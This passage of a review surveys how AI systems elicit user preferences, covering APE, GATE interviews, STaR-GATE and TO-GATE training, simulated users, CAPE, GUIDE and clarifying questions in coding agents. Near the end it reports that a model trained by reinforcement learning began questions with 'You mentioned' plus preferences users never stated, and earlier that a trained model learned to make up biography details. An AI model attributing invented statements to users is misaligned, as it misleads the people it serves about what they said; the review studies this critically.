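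APE's clearest advantage may be that its scores rose faster in the early rounds, especially on IDEA-Bench. That would matter to people who want their picture after answering four or five questions.

None of these tests shows what happens when the user's answers are unreliable. The simulated user could always consult the target or brief, and the researchers instructed it to analyse the options before choosing. A person with only a vague idea of the icon they want has no such reference to check.

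### A study with 128 people

Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people online and assigned each person one of eight tasks, such as designing a logo, an outfit or an ideal room. Participants came up with their own idea and had up to 15 minutes to make it. Half used APE, and half wrote and revised prompts themselves.

Afterwards, they rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the scores for negative statements and combined them into a total between 4 and 28. APE averaged 21.84 and manual prompting 18.23, a difference reported as a 19.8% increase in perceived alignment. But that percentage depends on where the scale starts. The 3.6-point difference is 15% of the range of possible totals, or about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale.

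Frequent users of image generators rated manual prompting higher than infrequent users did (19.7 against 17.6). With APE, both groups averaged about 21.8. This suggests that APE helps beginners more, but the study was too small to confirm it.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on a standard workload questionnaire, which covers factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. They could still have missed a small increase in workload.

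Participants needed an average of 4.9 images to get a satisfactory result with APE, compared with 8.1 with manual prompting. These counts exclude the pictures in APE's questions. APE users answered an average of between ten and eleven questions each, and every question included several newly generated pictures. APE therefore saved people from revising prompts, but probably did not save computation.

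### What the ratings can show

When people invent their own picture, only they can judge whether the result is what they wanted, so self-reports are necessary. In these reports, people said they felt better supported by APE than by an empty prompt box.

The ratings are weaker evidence that the images matched what people had in mind. Only one of the eight statements was directly about a mismatch between the image and the participant's aim. Others were about whether the system had helped participants clarify what they wanted or think of a wider range of images. A system that asks questions is likely to score well on these even if it chooses them badly. People may also adjust their memory of the original idea to fit an attractive result.

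The ratings also can't show which part of APE helped. The manual group had no questions, example pictures, requirements list or language model to write the prompt, and any of these could explain the difference. A third group with simpler questioning would have helped separate the effect of the selection rule from the rest.

M R and colleagues avoided self-reports by asking 76 people to recreate photographs and scoring each image by its similarity to the photograph. Participants wrote a prompt and answered an assistant's questions in text. The trained assistant's questions raised the score by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.009 for the untrained assistant's. Participants also answered fewer questions per image with the trained assistant (2.8 instead of 4.9), although both the questions and the answers were longer.

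This shows that better questions can improve results on a measure that doesn't depend on how people felt about the process. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, whereas people usually have to imagine what they want. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to wishes that are uncertain or still changing.

Such wishes did come up when people used APE. One participant said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". The question may have created this preference rather than uncovered it, and the alignment rating could rise in either case.

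### Using and ignoring the questions

Participants rated only 53% of APE's questions as useful. Some wanted to skip questions or go back, and some found the sequences too long. Wen and colleagues note that a question can narrow down the image without seeming useful. The rating may also be low because APE's rule for choosing questions can't recognise when a user doesn't care about the answer.

People chose "Other" for 31 of 676 answers (4.6%), and 46 of the 64 APE users never chose it. This could mean that the options covered most of what people wanted, or that people settled for something close because clicking was easier than typing. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation from their data.

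Participants added or changed a requirement in 13% of all actions. The list may have helped even people who never edited it, since they could check that APE had understood them. One participant praised being able to see and edit the requirements before creating an image.

### A list the user can correct

Users can't check Midjourney's profiles or PAMELA's user embeddings in this way. An APE user who notices too many sunsets in their images can delete the line about sunsets, but a Midjourney user can't find and delete that preference in their profile.

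Other systems apply the same idea to longer-lasting profiles. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) studies film and travel recommendations based on written profiles. A user can delete a wrongly inferred dislike or add an interest in horror films. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a research assistant lets users see, edit or switch off each inference it has made about them.

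An edit helps only if the system acts on it. APE writes its prompt from the list, so an edit to the list changes the prompt directly, but the image generator may still not follow it. Some participants reported wrong colours and small details even after answering the questions. In a recommender, an edit has to carry through several stages, from finding candidates to ranking them. *CLEAR* (2026) is designed to carry a user's edits through all of them.

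A profile can also seem accurate to the user but lead to poor recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendations in which people's sense of how well a written profile represented them correlated only weakly with the quality of the recommendations. Reading a profile therefore can't replace testing whether it predicts the user's choices.

Users can correct only the errors they notice. If APE's language model offers five styles from one artistic tradition, a user who doesn't know the other traditions won't notice that their styles are missing. APE's list can include a taste only if the language model proposes it as a feature or the user describes it. A user embedding can also capture a taste that is hard to describe, such as the Midjourney user flipvertical's feeling for narrative detail.

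## Language models that interview the user

APE asks about a single picture and mostly offers ready-made answers. A language model can also interview a person in words, then use the answers to predict what they would decide in new cases. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The paper was published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, but the experiments were first posted in 2023, so the results show what a model from that time could do with simple instructions. Researchers have since trained models specifically to ask better questions.

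### Why written specifications fail

When people write down what they want instead of being interviewed, they overlook cases they have not yet encountered. In the GATE experiments, some participants spent up to five minutes describing which online articles they like to read. On average, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the articles the model had to judge.

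People find it hard to put a vague preference into words, and what they write may not match what they would choose. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", then accepted an address ending in .edu.

Even an accurate description of a user's preferences can mislead the model, because the user does not know how the model will interpret it. Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve. They know which they mean, so the description seems complete to them.

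Li and colleagues use an invented reader to illustrate the benefit of an interview. In a written description of their interests, the reader says they like science and dislike finance. They mention tennis only when the model asks about hobbies. The model can then predict that they would read an article about Serena Williams's serve, which it had no reason to expect from the description alone.

### Three kinds of question

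Active learning can follow up on earlier answers, but usually only by asking the user to label more examples. A written prompt can express anything but allows no follow-up. GATE combines the follow-up of the one with the free expression of the other. Li and colleagues tested three versions, each limited to one kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
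| Example case | Would you read this article about fusion cuisine? | Concrete, and may raise a case the user had not considered | Covers one case at a time |
| Yes-or-no question | Do you enjoy articles about health? | Easy to answer, and covers many cases at once | Gives no reasons unless the user adds them |
| Open question | What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them? | Can bring up interests the model would not have guessed | Can be too broad or hard to answer |

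Before each question, GPT-4 receives the interview so far and a description of the task. It is instructed to write a short, jargon-free question that would reveal the most new information about the user. GPT-4 chooses the question directly from this prompt, whereas some other systems use an explicit probability model.

The researchers also tried letting people talk freely with the model. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed up on the latest answer so much that it strayed from the task. Restricting it to one kind of question reduced these problems.

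### From a transcript to a prediction

GATE uses the interview transcript itself as the user profile instead of converting the answers into utilities or a user embedding. GPT-4 reads the whole transcript and a new case, then estimates the probability that the user would say yes to it. The prediction's score is the probability GPT-4 gave to the user's actual answer. If GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when they say no.

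In the email task, the model asked one participant, "Should an email address contain at least one period (.) after the @ symbol?" The participant answered "no", but later accepted user@domain.edu as a valid address. When Li and colleagues gave the transcript to the newer GPT-4o, this answer led it to predict that the participant would reject the address. GPT-4, given the same transcript, predicted that they would accept it.

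The researchers treat the participant's "no" as noise, but the participant could have meant only that a period is not required. An address with a period would then still be acceptable, and the participant's answers would not conflict. An interview can therefore have the same problem as a written description, since the participant could not see how the model would interpret the answer.

### The experiments with 388 people

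The preregistered experiments covered three tasks. In each, people spent up to five minutes giving information about their preferences or beliefs, then judged new cases that the model also judged.

| Task | Participants | New cases | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 183 | 16 | Whether they would like to read an article |
| Moral reasoning | 121 | 28 | Whether stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable in a given situation |
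| Email addresses | 84 | 54 | Whether a string of text looks like a valid address |

Each participant used only one method. Besides the three kinds of interview, Li and colleagues tested written descriptions in all three tasks. In the article task, they also had some participants label random news articles and others label a deliberately varied selection. Each combination of task and method had between 19 and 31 participants.

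Li and colleagues define a good method as one that keeps both the user's effort and the prediction error low:

total cost = α × effort + β × prediction error

Here α and β set the weight of each. The experiments held the time limit constant and compared the predictions. The main measure is the area under the curve of average score improvement over time, in minutes, so it also rewards speed. Suppose two methods both improve the score by 0.10 in five minutes. If one improves steadily throughout, its area is 0.25. If the other climbs steadily to 0.10 in the first minute and stays there, its area is 0.45.

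On this measure, open questions did significantly better than all the other approaches in the article task and better than written descriptions in the email task. In the moral task, they did about as well as written descriptions. People generally found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often easier, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no. In the moral and email tasks, interviews raised more points that people had not considered than they did in the article task.

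An interview might also change the preferences it is meant to record. To check this, the researchers compared the judgments of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a description. For most cases, similar proportions of the two groups said yes. This is evidence against a large shift in one direction, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

### Where interviewing did not help

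The email result is weaker than it looks because the written descriptions were easy to beat. They made predictions slightly worse than giving the model no information about the person, and only the interviews with example cases did significantly better than no information. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts, open questions no longer did best on emails, but they still did best in the article task.

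Part of the advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, interviews generally still had higher average scores than the other methods, but the differences were not always significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns quickly from interviews and then levels off, after which further questions may not be worthwhile. The gains were smaller and more variable on another measure, which checks whether the model gives higher probabilities to the cases a person accepts than to those they reject.

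Interviews can also get stuck on one topic. The researchers repeated part of the article experiment with Mixtral, an open model, which did about as well as GPT-4 overall. One participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral kept asking about it. More than ten turns later, the participant asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked how running might build resilience in an emergency.

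### What changed between the two versions

The two versions report the same experiments with the same 388 people. The first version (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reported that interviews beat written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons on the speed-sensitive measure and in six of ten on the other. The 2025 version instead reports which kind of interview did well in which task. It also adds the final scores after five minutes and the tests with Mixtral and GPT-4o.

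The stated purpose of the email task also changed. The 2023 version presents the task as collecting requirements for software that checks addresses, while the 2025 version presents it as measuring what people believe about valid addresses, for example to adapt teaching to those beliefs. The new description fits the experiment better because the instructions asked participants for their intuition about what an address could look like. A developer might want software to reject an address they consider valid, so the experiment provides little evidence about software specifications.

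### Training a model to ask

GATE relies on a model's existing ability to ask questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as still rare in practice. One reason may be that standard training rewards individual responses that people like. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites research linking such training to fewer follow-up questions.

They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to ask better ones. The training involves two other models. A roleplayer answers questions as an invented person with a written biography. An oracle, GPT-4, sees the biography and writes an ideal answer for that person. The questioner sees only the request, such as a request for a pasta recipe. Each round of training has four steps:

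1. The questioner holds ten short conversations with the roleplayer about each request.
2. The original, untrained questioner reads each conversation. The conversation's score is the probability that this model would then give to the oracle's ideal answer.
3. The system keeps the conversation with the highest score.
4. It trains the questioner to ask questions like those in the best conversations.

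For example, if a person's answer shows that they are vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe becomes more probable, so the conversation gets a higher score without anyone having to rate the questions.

When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. They fixed this by also training it on its own answers. Training it on the oracle's answers did not work. Those answers mentioned details from the biography that had not come up in conversation, so the model learned to make up such details.

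After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. This advantage seems to depend largely on the trained model having learned to use what the roleplayer told it, not just on asking better questions. When the original model wrote answers based on the trained model's conversations instead of its own, GPT-4 preferred those answers only 57% of the time, and 50% after a third round.

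The ideal answers are also a questionable target. One invented person, Zara, is an astrophysicist who likes sailing and receives mysterious letters. GPT-4's ideal advice to her on preparing for a job interview mentions both the sailing and the letters. A conversation that uncovers these details would make this answer more probable and so get a high score. A real person preparing for an interview might find both the questions and the advice odd.

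### TO-GATE: learning from bad conversations too

STaR-GATE learns only from the best conversation in each group of ten. Dou and Liu (2026) argue in *TO-GATE* that it therefore never learns what to avoid, such as irrelevant questions. Their method also starts by training on the best conversations, but then contrasts each one with the worst from the same group. Both methods score a conversation by how probable it makes the ideal answer.

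The contrast uses direct preference optimization, a common method for training language models on pairs of better and worse outputs. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two sets of questions:

P(good over bad) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(g − b)))

Here g measures how much this stage of training has raised the probability that the model asks the good questions. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and b is the same measure for the bad questions. The setting β, which is 0.1 in TO-GATE, controls how strongly P responds to changes in g and b. Training adjusts the model to increase P, which starts at 50% because g and b are both zero. Doubling the probability of the good questions and halving that of the bad ones raises P only to about 53%, so training continues to push the model in the same direction.

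A person usually chooses the better option when this formula is used, but here a language model's probabilities determine which conversation is better. Any flaw in the ideal answers therefore affects what the model learns to ask.

TO-GATE applies the same contrast to the final answers that follow the good and bad conversations, and gives this contrast twice the weight of the one between questions. Dou and Liu tested the method on two small models, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before training. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, because the order of the answers can influence its judgment.

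| Model and training method | Trained model's answer first | Trained model's answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TO-GATE | 89.9% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B, STaR-GATE | 82.0% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-7B, contrast only | 73.7% | 49.0% | 61.3% |
| Gemma-7B, TO-GATE | 86.0% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemma-7B, STaR-GATE | 86.0% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-7B, contrast only | 67.0% | 46.2% | 56.6% |

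Swapping the order of the two responses GPT-4 compared changed TO-GATE's result with Mistral by almost 14 points, more than its nine-point lead over STaR-GATE. Averaging the two orders makes the comparison fairer, but such a large effect suggests that GPT-4 often favored neither response consistently. With Gemma, the lead was less than four points. The test included only ten invented users, so a lead that small might not hold for other people.

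Contrasting good and bad conversations did worse than STaR-GATE when the researchers skipped the initial training on good ones, which they attribute to noise in the automatically generated conversations. The full method averaged 83.2% with Mistral. Removing the contrast between questions lowered this to 77.5%, and removing the contrast between answers lowered it to 81.0%. These results are better evidence than STaR-GATE's that training on questions matters.

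The training signal was how probable the conversations made the ideal answers. After two rounds, this probability continued to rise, but the model's own answers did not consistently get better.

Neither method directly teaches a model when a question is worth asking. *SpeakRL* (2025) teaches both when to ask and what to ask through reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards. The trained models completed more tasks with shorter conversations.

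### From simulated users to people

No person answered a question or judged a result in the main STaR-GATE and TO-GATE tests. In a longer version of their paper, Dou and Liu (2025) acknowledge that eliciting preferences from real people could be "slightly different from the simulations". The difference may be more than slight, because a roleplayer with a written biography has fixed preferences and doesn't get bored. It can also make up a plausible answer when the biography doesn't cover a question, whereas a person may not know what they want.

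The results depend on which model plays the user. STaR-GATE's 72% fell to 65% and 62% when Andukuri and colleagues replaced the roleplayer with each of two other models. They suggest the replacements may have been less capable. But real users also differ from the roleplayer used in training, and many give short or vague answers.

Li and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have led them to the same conclusions about GATE. The methods that worked better with simulated users generally also worked better with people in the article and email tasks, but not in the moral task. A prompt such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics" may be too simple to reproduce how someone judges a theft of bread.

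In a larger comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. The same AI agent served them all. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier because they were more cooperative than people and gave more information at once. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong. A system that learns to ask questions by practising on such users may depend on full answers and cope badly with a reply like "not sure".

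More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to behave more like the people in their study, some aspects of its behaviour improved, but its overall similarity to people fell. The human participants were also playing roles with goals written for them, so they did not have to work out what they wanted either.

Simulated users can make a system look better or worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A question-asking system tuned on simulated users could therefore work worse for some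 groups without its developers noticing.

Gains from simulation can still carry over to people. The question-asking model that M R and colleagues trained on simulated users also did better than its untrained version when people recreated photographs, although the gain was small. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then testing with people on a smaller set of tasks whether the same system still does best. Neither STaR-GATE nor TO-GATE has been tested this way. Their conversations last at most three rounds, so even a successful test would reveal little about how people cope with a long interview.

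Tests with people can also reveal effects that a simulated user's answers would not. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied. But people also spent less time checking the assistant's responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke an explicit requirement.

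In one experiment, people were more likely to miss an error in the assistant's response when it concerned the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask what style of hotel someone likes, then suggest one in that style that exceeds their budget. The responses always respected the preferences people had given in their answers, which may have made the rest look right too.

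## Using earlier users' answers to ask a new user fewer questions

Every question that an interviewer such as GATE asks takes up the user's time. A system that has already questioned other people can save some of that time, because preferences tend to occur together. People who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

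Earlier users' answers matter most at a cold start, when the system has no answers from the new user and its predictions depend entirely on its prior. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured how much a good prior helps on seven datasets of people's choices. One covers trips in London, where people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport. With no data on a person's own choices, a model fitted to other travellers correctly predicted that person's mode of transport 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

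A new service has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model estimate a user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel, and built the prior from those estimates. On the London trips, this prior was right 62% of the time when the model also knew facts such as the traveller's age and whether the household had a car. But on a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, it did only as well as a prior built from surveying about 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset.

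### One answer as evidence about another

Suppose a system has answers from three earlier users, Ana, Ben and Cara, and at first treats a new user as equally likely to resemble each of them. It asks the new user to choose between options A and B, and the user chooses A.

| Earlier user | Chance of choosing A | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of preferring a dark screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
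| Ana | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

By Bayes' rule, Ana's new weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.56.

The new user's choice of A also changes the system's prediction about dark screens, which it has not asked about. Averaged over the three earlier users, the chance that the new user prefers a dark screen rises from 47% with the old weights to 62% with the new ones. If Ana, Ben and Cara had all had the same chance of preferring dark screens, the choice of A would not have changed this prediction.

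### CAPE: five questions about how to answer

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (February 2026) applies this idea to language models in a system called CAPE. A physical therapist who asks how to treat lower back pain may want anatomical detail, while a patient who asks the same question may want simple advice. Cold starts can recur even for regular users when a new task involves preferences that didn't come up in their earlier requests.

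CAPE first learns from complete profiles of earlier users, which record their preferences on matters such as humour, formal definitions or real-world examples. For each problem, it considers 15 possible preferences and fits a weighted sum to predict each one from the other 14. The inputs are whether the user has answered a question about each of those 14 and, if so, what they said. CAPE has about 12,000 parameters across all the problems, while the language models it was compared with have 8 billion.

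A new user then answers five questions, one preference at a time. The researchers tried several rules for choosing the next question:

- picking one at random
- asking the question whose answer is hardest to predict
- asking the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the other preferences

They also tried adding some randomness to the last two rules, and used whichever rule worked best in each subject. After the fifth answer, CAPE predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes a response to fit that profile.

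The test covered four subjects, with 100 problems in each and 50 simulated users per problem. GPT-4.1 also judged how well each response matched the user's true profile. In the table, 0 is the score of a response written with no information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written from the true profile.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
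|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model with instructions to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM, trained for conversation in general | 5 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Small language model trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of earlier users | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

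A baseline that gave every user the average preferences scored 75.5 without asking anything, and CAPE's five questions added only about five points to that. The researchers instead emphasise CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning.

Choosing the questions carefully added even less. On the judge's original five-point scale, random questions scored within 0.01 of the best selection rule in every subject. In another comparison, careful selection needed five questions to match random selection with six. The learned connections between preferences mattered far more. Without them, the score stayed close to the one obtained with average preferences, however many questions the system asked. This makes sense because each user cared about only two to four preferences, so most questions missed them.

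Reinforcement learning did worse although it had the same profiles. It received only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. With 20 preferences to ask about, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. The trained model settled on nearly fixed lists of questions. On one medical problem, it asked eight very different users the same first three questions. One of these users, an invented violin maker, wanted symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and information at his own pace. The model asked him about storytelling and hands-on checks instead, and he had no strong preference on four of its five questions.

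When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE asked them different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time. For example, it asked about humour when a user liked a conversational tone, and about formal definitions when a user disliked it. CollabLLM varied its follow-up questions 28% to 44% of the time but still had the lowest average score, because its questions were too general.

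The simulated users gave short, consistent answers. The researchers acknowledge that real people's answers may be noisy or change over time, which could make it less reliable to infer one preference from another.

### A mixture of earlier users for interface design

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) tested a similar approach with real people. Their system chooses between app screens that a language model designs on request. It can't offer settings for a screen that doesn't exist yet, so it has to learn the user's taste from other screens.

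Twenty people with some knowledge of design each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, saying which was better and whether it was much better. On average, any two of them made the same choice 62.4% of the time. Their agreement scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about forms and least about screens such as media players and logins.

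Thirteen of the participants later explained their choices on the 106 most divisive pairs. They often mentioned the same features but disagreed about what they wanted, such as whether colours should be light or dark, or whether a screen should be simple or complete. They kept 92.7% of their original choices, so most of the disagreement was not due to carelessness.

The system describes a new user as a mixture of these earlier users and updates the weights as in the example with Ana, Ben and Cara. It asks about eight pairs, choosing those it expects to give the most information about which earlier users the new user resembles. It combines similar users' actual choices, whereas PAMELA blends their user embeddings.

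To predict a choice between two new screens, the system finds the 100 pairs in its collection that look most like the new pair. It scores each earlier user's judgment of those pairs from 2 (the first screen is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). It then averages the scores, giving more weight to closer visual matches and to users who resemble the new one. Suppose Ana scored a similar pair 2, while Ben and Cara each scored it −1. With equal weights, the scores would cancel out. With the weights updated after the new user chose A, the total is 0.56 × 2 − 0.31 − 0.13, or about 0.7, so the system predicts the first screen.

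Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user. With no answers from that person, the system correctly predicted 61.12% of their choices. After eight answers, which take two to three minutes, it predicted 62.05%. The new user's answers therefore added less than one percentage point, and nearly all of the accuracy came from the earlier users' shared taste. The system still did better than the strongest alternative, an established recommendation method that predicted 59.80%, and better than GPT-5.2, which predicted 56.78% with the same eight answers.

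A second study, with 12 new people, produced a more encouraging result. Each person described their taste in writing and answered eight pairwise comparisons. For each of 20 new requests, a language model used the description to design 16 screens. The system picked one using the person's comparison answers, while the same language model picked one using the written description. People then compared the two chosen screens and two others, made without this selection step, in pairs. The system's picks won 60.35% of their comparisons and the language model's won 50.9%.

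Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the eight answers, but they did not test a version that gave every earlier user equal weight. That version might have done nearly as well, since the system could predict people's choices almost as accurately before they answered any questions as it did afterward. The study shows that people liked the screens the system picked, but not how much of this was due to personalization.

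### GUIDE: comparisons, rules and free text

CAPE and the interface system each use one kind of question. GUIDE, the portfolio recommender from September 2026, uses several kinds and combines the answers in one probability distribution over 200 candidate descriptions of the user. Each description has its own weights for factors such as risk, fees and returns. Every answer changes the probabilities, including free text such as "I love volatility", but GUIDE limits how far a single statement can shift them.

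Some statements don't fit this scheme, however. Suppose an investor says "nothing above 40% risk" but otherwise mostly wants high returns, and can choose from three portfolios:

| Portfolio | Risk | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 6% |
| Middle | 35% | 8% |
| Bold | 45% | 12% |

The investor wants Middle. A weighted sum would score each portfolio as its return minus w times its risk, where w is how much the investor dislikes risk. Middle beats Cautious only if w is below 0.13, and it beats Bold only if w is above 0.4, so no value of w puts Middle first. With a low w, the top score goes to Bold, which the investor has ruled out. With a w high enough to exclude Bold, it goes to Cautious. The investor isn't trading risk against return at 40%, so no exchange rate between them describes the preference.

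Tiwari and colleagues therefore store firm rules separately. Any portfolio that breaks a hard rule is excluded from the final recommendation, so the weights only have to rank the rest. A soft rule, such as a preference for staying under 40%, lowers the probability of descriptions of the user that conflict with it, without ruling them out.

People sometimes say "never" when they mean "rarely". If a portfolio would rank highly except that it breaks a rule, GUIDE can ask the user whether the rule is firm and what the limit is. It also downgrades a hard rule if the user's choices repeatedly break it. UserAlign has no such correction for mistaken answers.

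The tests provide little evidence of how well these rules work. Tiwari and colleagues modeled each simulated investor's true preferences as a weighted sum, which can't represent a firm limit, and calculated regret from that sum. They have not yet tested GUIDE with people.

The tests also provide only weak evidence that population data helped. In a version that asked only for comparisons, adding the data barely changed regret at the first turn (0.444 with the data, 0.442 without). The data may help when combined with the search for relevant dimensions, but the tests included no version with the search alone for comparison.

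### A user unlike anyone in the data

Suppose another new user loves option A but hates dark screens. None of the three earlier users has this combination, since Ana likes both and Cara likes neither. Ana's weight rises when the user chooses A, then falls when they choose a light screen. The weights are now 0.30 for Ana, 0.41 for Ben and 0.30 for Cara, and the system predicts a 53% chance that the user will choose A and a 47% chance that they prefer dark screens, the same as before it asked anything.

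More answers would not solve the problem. If the user kept choosing A and light screens, the weight would shift to Ben, who has no preference either way, and both predictions would approach 50%. The system would treat the user as indifferent despite their consistent choices, because it can only describe them as a mixture of earlier users.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found a similar problem in personalized reward models. They compared accuracy for the 15% of simulated users whose preferences were least common with accuracy for everyone else:

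| Reward model | Users with rare preferences | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| GPO, which infers a user's taste from a few examples | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| VPL, which also infers it from examples | 50.3% | 86.7% |
| P-RLHF, which trains an embedding for each user | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% |

For people with rare preferences, GPO was wrong roughly two thirds of the time, worse than a coin flip and much worse than the model that ignored individual differences. Zhao and colleagues explain that common preferences dominate what the model learns because they appear more often and more consistently in the training data. PAFO trains a separate model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the judgments of the model for the relevant group. This narrows the gap, but only for the kinds of preferences included in the training data.

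Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, rated five types of reward model on how well they adapted to new users and how well they served minority users, whose choices a majority vote would predict less than half the time. None did well on both. A separate model for each person served minority users well but adapted poorly to new users, while VPL did the reverse. This suggests a trade-off, since a system that relies heavily on other people's answers learns quickly about users who resemble them but makes more mistakes about those who don't.

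The tests of CAPE and GUIDE may understate these mistakes. CAPE left out any preference that fewer than three users had, and GUIDE by default learns rules only about groups that make up at least 5% of the population.

### Preferences the user never stated

A wrong prediction is harder to notice when it concerns something the user never mentioned. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) counts a claim about a user as acceptable if it restates what they said or extends it by one common-sense step. A claim based on a stereotype about their age or job, or on nothing at all, counts as over-inference. GUIDE might learn from survey data that investors over 55 tend to plan for the short term. This is a reasonable starting assumption if later answers can change it, but applying it to a 60-year-old without asking would be stereotyping. CAPE's predictions have statistical support, but they can be just as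 wrong for someone whose preferences don't follow the usual pattern.

Training can teach a system to attribute invented preferences to a user. In one of the CAPE experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning began its questions with phrases such as "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never expressed. The simulated user accepted these claims, so nothing in the training discouraged them.

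The CAPE paper recommends letting users correct inferred preferences and telling them when a response relies on inference. But the paper's prompt for GPT-4.1 does not distinguish inferred preferences from stated ones. It describes the predicted profile as information gathered from a conversation with the user, although CAPE never asked about most of it.

As its main safeguard, GUIDE writes each rule from the survey data as a plain sentence, which a developer can accept, edit or delete before the rule affects any user. A developer can catch an implausible rule about older investors this way, but not a plausible one that is wrong for a particular person. To catch that kind of error, GUIDE asks the user to make a few comparisons before it gives a recommendation, choosing those most likely to overturn it. If an answer does overturn it, GUIDE goes back to asking questions. An atypical user may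 therefore have to answer more questions than others to get an equally good recommendation.

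## Coding assistants that ask about missing requirements

A wrong guess about a specification gives the user a program that does the wrong thing, rather than just a picture or an app screen they like less, and they may not find out until someone relies on it. Requests for software have gaps for the same reasons as other written descriptions, and a coding agent (a language model that can read and edit files and run commands) has to fill each one. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, its model Claude often fills them with standard industry practice, which may not suit the task.

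### How Claude Code asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can ask one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each. Claude writes the questions and options, then stops work until the user answers. Some questions accept several answers, and options can include a mock-up where a visual comparison helps, such as a choice between layouts. Anthropic advises developers who build the tool into their own applications to add an "Other" choice for free text.

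Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two earlier designs for having Claude ask users questions, both of which failed. In the first, Claude submitted its questions together with a finished plan, which confused it because the user's answers might contradict the plan. In the second, Claude wrote its questions as specially formatted text but sometimes added sentences or dropped options.

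Claude asks questions most often in plan mode, where it reads the code and proposes changes but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. Planning takes time, so Anthropic recommends skipping it for any change the user could describe in one sentence.

The code editor Cursor works in much the same way. In its *Plan Mode*, the agent asks questions, studies the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit before telling the agent to build it. Cursor also suggests this mode when a request contains words typical of complex tasks.

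### What happens to the answers

Claude Code returns each answer to Claude as the text of the question paired with the chosen option. Claude uses the answers in its plan, which the user can open in a text editor and correct. Like APE's list of requirements for an image, the plan is a readable record of what the agent has inferred about what the user wants.

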